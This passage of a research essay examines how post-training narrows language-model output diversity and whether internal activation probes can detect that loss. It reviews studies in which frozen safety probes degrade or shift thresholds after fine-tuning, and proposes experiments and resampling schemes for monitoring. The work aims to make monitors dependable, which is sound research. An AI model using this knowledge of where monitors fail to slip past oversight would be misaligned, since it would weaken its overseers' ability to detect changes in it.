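Karouzos and colleagues also tried a change at generation time, making the Think models answer without first writing out their reasoning. Accuracy fell on hard tasks but diversity hardly changed, so they conclude that the collapse is in the weights. In the same study, Instruct's SFT stage started from the collapsed Think model and recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity, which suggests that further training can partly reverse the collapse. It is unclear whether this stage revived old alternatives or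 taught new ones, because its training examples came from several other models.

### Asking for several answers in one run

A different prompt can produce alternatives that resampling the original prompt rarely does. Zhang and colleagues propose Verbalized Sampling, which prompts a model for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, and a probability for each. For creative writing, they report 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of direct prompting, with no loss of factual accuracy or safety. This is good evidence that the model could still produce many alternatives after training.

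The request for probabilities in Verbalized Sampling may contribute little. On simple questions with many correct answers, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a prompt that only asks for all the answers. With up to 100 answers, that prompt covered 92.4% of the correct ones for Llama 8B and 92.8% for GPT-4o, while the original Verbalized Sampling prompt covered 89.3% and 77.6%. Most of the gain in variety probably comes from writing the answers as a list, because the earlier answers are in the model's context and it can avoid repeating them.

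For the same reason, the variety within a list does not estimate D for the original prompt. Five answers in one list are not independent runs. A model might give the same list of five different answers every time, and then two runs of the list prompt would not differ.

A different prompt can also make the answers cluster around different options. When Parikh asked 44 models for a fruit, they named only 4 kinds. When asked for an unusual fruit, they named 12, but durian and rambutan made up 78% of the answers.

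The prompt also doesn't seem to recover all the variety lost in training. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) restores selected layers of a trained model to their values from before post-training. When both used Verbalized Sampling, the restored models still gave more varied answers than the ordinary ones in all three model families.

If the stated probabilities were accurate, a single run could give an estimate of D. Five answers with a stated probability of 0.2 each would imply a D of 0.8. In the prompt, which *Gacha Decoding* (2026) reproduces, the model is told to give each response's probability "relative to the full distribution". That could mean the distribution of the trained model's own answers or the range of answers that people might give. Only probabilities for the model's own answers would give an estimate of D, and checking that estimate would require sampling the original prompt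 many times.

A model that can state the right probabilities may still fail to follow them when it samples, so stated probabilities are a poor substitute for repeated runs. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asserts this mismatch in its title, and *Sample What You Say* (2026) proposes training models to close the gap. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found a related failure when they asked Olmo-3-7B-Instruct for random digits. All three-digit sequences should have been equally likely, but a few were orders of magnitude more probable than the rest. They also report that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answers Valparaíso when asked for a random city.

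### When the answers should agree

Training is meant to remove some variety, such as the variety that comes from wrong answers. On GSM8K, where each problem has one correct answer, the Olmo 3 base model was right 56% of the time and the Think model 93%. If each model were equally accurate on every problem and no two wrong answers matched, D over final answers would fall from 1 − 0.56² = 0.69 to 1 − 0.93² = 0.14.

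Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among correct outputs only, to estimate how much of the loss was not explained by the removal of errors. On tasks where a program can check the answer, the share of the loss that remained varied widely. It was 83% for following formatting instructions, 57–64% for mathematics, 38% for one set of programming tasks (MBPP) and less than 10% for another (HumanEval). Because the final answer to a mathematics problem is fixed, the diversity lost there is in how the models present solutions, which matters less to someone who wants only the answer.

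Losing alternatives matters more to someone who samples several solutions and takes the most common answer. On GSM8K, voting over 16 samples improved the base model's accuracy by 24 points and Think's by only 0.4. Much of this difference arose because Think had little room to improve, but even at equal accuracy on mathematics tasks, models with more varied correct solutions gained more from voting. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate because the most common answer was often wrong.

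Narrowing can even reduce the number of problems a model can solve in several attempts. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) say that RL with automatically checked answers often raises accuracy on one attempt while lowering the chance of at least one success in k attempts. A model that solves every problem half the time would almost always succeed at least once in ten attempts. If training made it always solve 60% of the problems and never solve the rest, its accuracy on one attempt would rise from 50% to 60%, but the share of problems it solved within ten attempts would fall from nearly 100% to 60%.

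Training can improve answers without reducing their variety. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains Qwen3-8B with numbered roles and rewards an answer for differing from those of other roles, but only if its quality passes a threshold. Diversity on open-ended tasks rose by 155.5%, and average accuracy on general benchmarks rose by 10.3 percentage points. In 100 answers to "Name a shade of blue", the trained model gave 40 different shades, compared with about 18 before training. Some of that variety comes from changing the role number in the prompt rather than from running the same prompt again. Users can leave the role out to get the model's standard behaviour, for example when asking for Einstein's birthday.

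## Whether an internal monitor would notice that alternatives are gone

A probe can predict how much a model's answers vary and still fail to detect when that variation disappears. Kossen et al. and Yu et al. both tested their probes on the models used to train them, and left those models unchanged. To detect a loss of variation, a probe must stay accurate after the context or the weights change, and how likely that is depends on which one changed.

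### A new context or new weights

Let h(x, θ) be the hidden states that a model with weights θ produces on prompt x, and D(x, θ) the cross-trial divergence for that prompt. A probe g fitted on the original weights θ₀ gives

g(h(x, θ₀)) ≈ D(x, θ₀)

for prompts like those in its training set. If only the context changes, x becomes x′ and the weights stay the same. The right answer is then D(x′, θ₀), the same function at a new input. Suppose an operator adds the line "When asked for a tree, answer oak" to every prompt. The prompt's hidden states then include the effect of this line, and the unseen-branch argument does not apply because it needs two sets of weights.

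Kossen and colleagues' probe tracked a change of this kind when they gave the model passages containing the answers. A probe may still fail on an unusual context, but training it on more varied prompts could fix that.

If training changes the weights to θ₁, the probe outputs g(h(x, θ₁)), but the correct value is D(x, θ₁). The original fitting does not ensure that the two agree. The change from model A to model B removes an answer beyond the fork, and a probe at the prompt that was right for A still outputs 0.5 although D is now 0. The change from A to C closes the fork itself, and its effect on the probe depends on which weights changed. If the hidden state that produces the first token changes, the probe's output may change too. If only the unembedding step changes, the hidden states stay the same and the loss is visible only in the token probabilities.

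Ordinary training also slightly shifts the hidden states at the prompt and after L, but a linear probe may not detect the shift. The probe's score is w·h + b, which changes only when h moves along w. In 4,096 dimensions, a random displacement typically has about 1/64 of its length along any given direction, so the states could move a long way with little effect on the score.

Training moves the states systematically, so the score could also shift for reasons unrelated to D, such as a new tone of voice. If many kinds of training that remove alternatives moved the states in a similar way, a monitor could learn that pattern from examples. Whether they do would have to be tested.

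### Old probes on updated models

The closest evidence comes from probes that detect safety-related properties of prompts. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two models with about 2 and 7 billion parameters, then applied them unchanged after twelve kinds of update. Fine-tuning lowered a probe's AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43–54% of cases, while quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits, did so in only 1–3%. In the cases Duan checked, new probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost accuracy, so the information had mostly survived in a form the old probes could not detect.

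Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found that probes were much more stable. He trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models and applied them to each model's instruction-tuned version and to a version trained on another model's reasoning. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17–35°, but AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. A 35° rotation by itself leaves cos 35°, or 82%, of the separation along the old direction.

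The choice of task may explain part of the disagreement. Tsatsos used XSTest, a set of safe prompts that contain alarming words and matching unsafe prompts. Duan's probe for XSTest was also the most robust of his four, with a drop of 0.05 or more in 8% of cases, compared with 57% for a probe that detects personal data. But *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also used XSTest and reports losses of roughly 0.08–0.10 in AUROC after a small amount of refusal training on a 3-billion-parameter model. A probe's stability after one update is therefore only weak evidence that it will remain stable after another.

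Even a stable AUROC would not be enough to detect erasure, because AUROC measures only ranking. If training cut D from 0.6 to 0.3 on one prompt and from 0.4 to 0.2 on another, the prompts would stay in the same order. A monitor has to estimate the level of D accurately, and levels are less stable than rankings. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set a threshold at which a probe flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with an updated version.

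The false positive rate (the share of harmless prompts flagged) at least doubled in ten of 18 such comparisons and at least halved in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. If the scores follow a normal distribution with a constant spread, the worst case corresponds to a shift of about 1.3 standard deviations. A similar shift in the scores of a probe for D could look like a large change in variation when none had occurred, or cancel out a real one.

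Both studies also repaired their probes without new labels. Shire and Kim reset the threshold using stored harmless prompts. Duan fitted a map from the updated model's hidden states back to the original ones, which repaired all 111 cases that needed it. These repairs work because harmless prompts are still harmless after the model changes.

D depends on the model as well as the prompt, so the same repairs could hide an erasure. Suppose a map M turned the new hidden states exactly into the old ones. Then

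g(M h(x, θ₁)) = g(h(x, θ₀)) ≈ D(x, θ₀)

and the probe would report the old divergence even if training had removed every alternative. Recalibrating a probe for D therefore requires fresh samples from the updated model.

The type of training may matter too. Shire and Kim describe a concurrent study that applied frozen probes throughout the post-training of OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B. Most of the gap between frozen and retrained probes appeared at supervised fine-tuning, the stage where Olmo 3 also lost most of its diversity. An old probe may therefore be least reliable at the stage where a monitor for erasure would be most useful.

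In a preliminary experiment, Tsatsos found that models trained only with reinforcement learning had almost the same hidden states on a prompt as the base model, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998, or an angle of at most about 1°. If that training had removed alternatives, a probe at the prompt would have had little change to detect. But he did not measure variation between runs, and this kind of training removed little of the diversity in the Olmo 3 comparison, so the hidden states may have changed little because little diversity was lost.

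### Signals that last, and signals that warn early

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, studied whether training leaves a sign of prediction errors that can be read from the hidden states. His probe predicts how badly a model does on each token of a Wikipedia text. He measures the signal as the rank correlation that remains after controlling for the probability of the most likely token and the length of the hidden-state vector.

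Instruction tuning left this signal largely intact. Across five sizes of Qwen 2.5 and one Mistral model, the correlation changed by between −0.009 and +0.097. Pretraining weakened the signal in some models. In Pythia 1.4B, the correlation fell from 0.314 early in training to 0.106 at the end, while perplexity improved from 136 to 18. The correlation temporarily recovered to 0.214 during this decline, so the result at any one checkpoint may be misleading.

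The instruction-tuning result does not show that a probe would detect the loss of alternatives. Carmichael fitted a new probe to each model, so he did not test whether a probe fitted before tuning still works afterward. The correlation also measures how well a probe ranks tokens within one model, so it could be 0.26 both for a model whose answers vary widely and for one that always gives the same answer.

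The Pythia result is more useful as a warning that refitting the probe would not recover a signal for D if it disappeared from the hidden states in the same way. Carmichael's controls removed 60% of the raw correlation on average across 14 models, so a probe for D needs a similar comparison with token entropy, which takes no extra work to record.

*Silent Collapse* (Zhang, 2026) makes a more direct claim about early warning. Zhang repeatedly trained a small language model on mixtures with a growing share of text from its own earlier generations. Zhang reports that predictive entropy and representation drift fall before the usual test scores get worse, and that in some settings the model's coverage of rare cases also shrinks.

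None of these measures comes from a single run:

| Measure | How Zhang computes it |
|---|---|
| Anchor entropy | Average predictive entropy over a fixed set of prompts (2,000 in the story experiments), compared with the first generation |
| Representation drift | Distance between the average hidden states of successive generations on the fixed set |
| Tail coverage | Share of rare image classes that receive a probability above a threshold |

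In the paper, tail coverage applies only to the image classifier, where coverage was often lost after entropy fell. It is therefore a poor candidate for an early warning in language models.

In five repetitions with short stories, anchor entropy (or drift, when entropy was ambiguous) crossed its alarm level at a median of generation 4. Perplexity rose above five times its minimum and stayed there at a median of generation 6. The entropy or drift alarm came first in every repetition, but its lead depends on the chosen thresholds. In a further test with GPT-2, entropy fell below half its starting value at generation 4, and perplexity passed five times its minimum at generation 7. But perplexity had already risen from 23.0 to 50.1 by generation 4, so a perplexity alarm set at twice the minimum would have gone off in the same generation as the entropy alarm.

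The entropy alarm can also go off without a later collapse. When Zhang mixed 10% real text into GPT-2's training data, entropy fell below half by generation 2, but perplexity never rose above 34.0 and ended at 29.7. This was a false alarm if the aim is to predict failing scores. It might still have correctly signaled lost variety, but Zhang did not measure how much repeated answers to one prompt differed.

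Anchor entropy still has the practical advantage that both generations process the same prompts, so the random wording of fresh runs adds no noise to the comparison. It can reveal a fork that has closed at the next token, as in the change from A to C, but it would miss the change from A to B, where the lost alternative comes after a fork that is still open.

### Traces of removed text

A model may also keep internal traces of text that it no longer produces. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, trained eight small models to memorise one secret each, such as a name or number, then tried to make them unlearn it. The secret's probability fell below 2% in four models and remained between 14% and 99.9% in the other four. A probe for the memorised text had an accuracy of 1.000 in all eight.

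The probe could hardly have failed, because each model held only one secret and the probe had a single memorised example to separate from the rest. Rupa and Andy call it "saturated by construction". It reads 1.000 whether or not the behaviour is gone, so its score does not prove that memories survive unlearning.

Their test with nine secrets in one model is better, because the probe had to classify secrets it had not seen in training. They trained a copy of the model to imitate another model that had never memorised the secrets. The copy gave the secrets a probability of about 0.00003, but the probe still classified 92% of cases correctly, compared with at most 66% for the model that the copy imitated. If lost answers leave similar traces, a probe might still detect Y after the model has stopped giving it.

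The comparison with lost answers is only an analogy. Memorised strings are not alternative answers to a question, and Rupa and Andy fitted their probes after the unlearning. They also report a problem that could affect any such test. After they applied one of their own methods, a new probe got every label wrong at the last layer. Reversing the probe's answers would have made them all correct, so its accuracy of 0 did not show that the information was gone.

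### An experiment that would decide the matter

The evidence so far covers either probes on changed models or variation between runs, but not both together. A decisive experiment would fit a probe for D on one model, freeze it, and then make several kinds of change. For each prompt, researchers would sample runs before and after and compare

predicted change = g(h(x′, θ₁)) − g(h(x, θ₀))

with

measured change = D̂(x′, θ₁) − D̂(x, θ₀)

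where x′ = x if only the weights change, and θ₁ = θ₀ if only the context does. If D fell from 0.60 to 0.20 on average while the probe's reading fell from 0.58 to 0.52, the probe would have registered 15% of the loss.

The changes should include some that leave D alone, since a probe that reports a loss after every update is no use:

| Change | Expected effect on D | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Add a passage with the answer | Falls | Whether the probe follows a new context |
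| Add a passage without the answer | Little change | Whether it merely detects passages |
| Train the model to take one branch (A to C) | Falls | Whether it registers a closed fork |
| Change only the answer after R (A to B) | Falls | Whether it misses an unseen branch |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on narrow examples | Falls | Whether real training leaves a usable trace |
| Fine-tuning on varied examples | Little change or a rise | Whether it mistakes any training for a loss |

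Changing A into B would require training that penalises any shift in the hidden states at the prompt and after L. In a real model, these states would probably still shift slightly, and the size of the shift would be informative. Researchers could also train a second monitor on examples of some changes and test it on others, to see whether losses of variety share a recognisable pattern.

A second model's reading of the same text would be a useful control, as in the experiment by Zur and colleagues. Here the second model's weights would stay fixed, so its reading of a fixed prompt could not change when only the first model's weights change. Its reading could change only in response to text generated later, for instance if the first model writes in a more uniform style after training. Token entropy should be a further baseline.

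Researchers should select prompts with one batch of runs and measure D with another, so that chance variation in the first batch is not mistaken for a later loss. With 500 prompts, 100 runs each and 400 tokens per run, each version of the model would generate 20 million tokens. The original and six changed versions would generate 140 million in total, which is feasible for a small open model.

If the probe tracked the context changes but missed the alternatives lost in ordinary training, its users would have to resample after each update. If it tracked both and did not signal a loss after harmless training, it could serve as a monitor in practice, even though the change from A to B would remain possible in theory.

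No published study appears to have run this experiment. Kossen and colleagues tested one change of context, without the irrelevant passage as a control. Duan tested many changes to the weights, but his labels described the prompts. Karouzos and colleagues sampled outputs after each training stage of Olmo 3 but did not test a probe. Adding a probe to their design would be an obvious first step.

### Monitoring every run and resampling a few

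Until someone runs the experiment, an operator can combine an internal monitor that takes little compute with a small amount of resampling. The monitor would record token entropy and a probe's reading on every run. For a random share of prompts, the operator would also run the model once more and check whether the two answers differ. Over m such prompts, the share of differing pairs is an unbiased estimate of average D, with a standard error of at most 0.5/√m.

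A service that handles 10,000 runs a day could resample 400 of them, which would add about 4% more generation. The standard error of average D would be at most 0.025. If average D fell from 0.50 to 0.40 between one day and the next, the drop would be nearly three times the standard error of the difference.

The operator can use the same pairs to recalibrate the probe. Suppose the probe reads about 0.6 on 100 of the resampled prompts, but only 25 of those 100 pairs differ. A reading of 0.6 then corresponds to a D of about 0.25. If the readings are no longer related to how often pairs differ, the operator can train a new probe on pairs from the current model.

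The operator has to choose prompts at random. Resampling only when the probe shows low variation would miss every run where an outdated probe still shows high variation.

An average can hide a loss of variation on a small share of prompts. If training removes all variation from 2% of prompts, where D had been 0.5, the average D falls by only 0.01. An operator should therefore also keep a fixed set of prompts where alternatives matter, and sample each one repeatedly before and after every change to the weights.

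The operator can do a quicker first check with stored runs from the old model. This means feeding their text to the new model and comparing its probabilities with the old ones, without generating new text. Suppose model A gave Y after R with probability 0.999 and model B gives it with probability 0.001. A stored run of R then Y has about 10 bits more surprisal under B, while a run of L then X shows no change. The check works only if the stored runs include the lost alternative. A large rise in surprisal may also mean that the new model words the same answer differently, so the operator still needs fresh samples to confirm a loss.

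Duan recommends rechecking probes after any fine-tuning, with lighter spot checks after quantisation. That is sensible for D too, provided the check uses newly sampled answers. Someone who uses a model only through an API may not know when the provider has changed the weights, so it is worth regularly resampling a few prompts even when no change is apparent.
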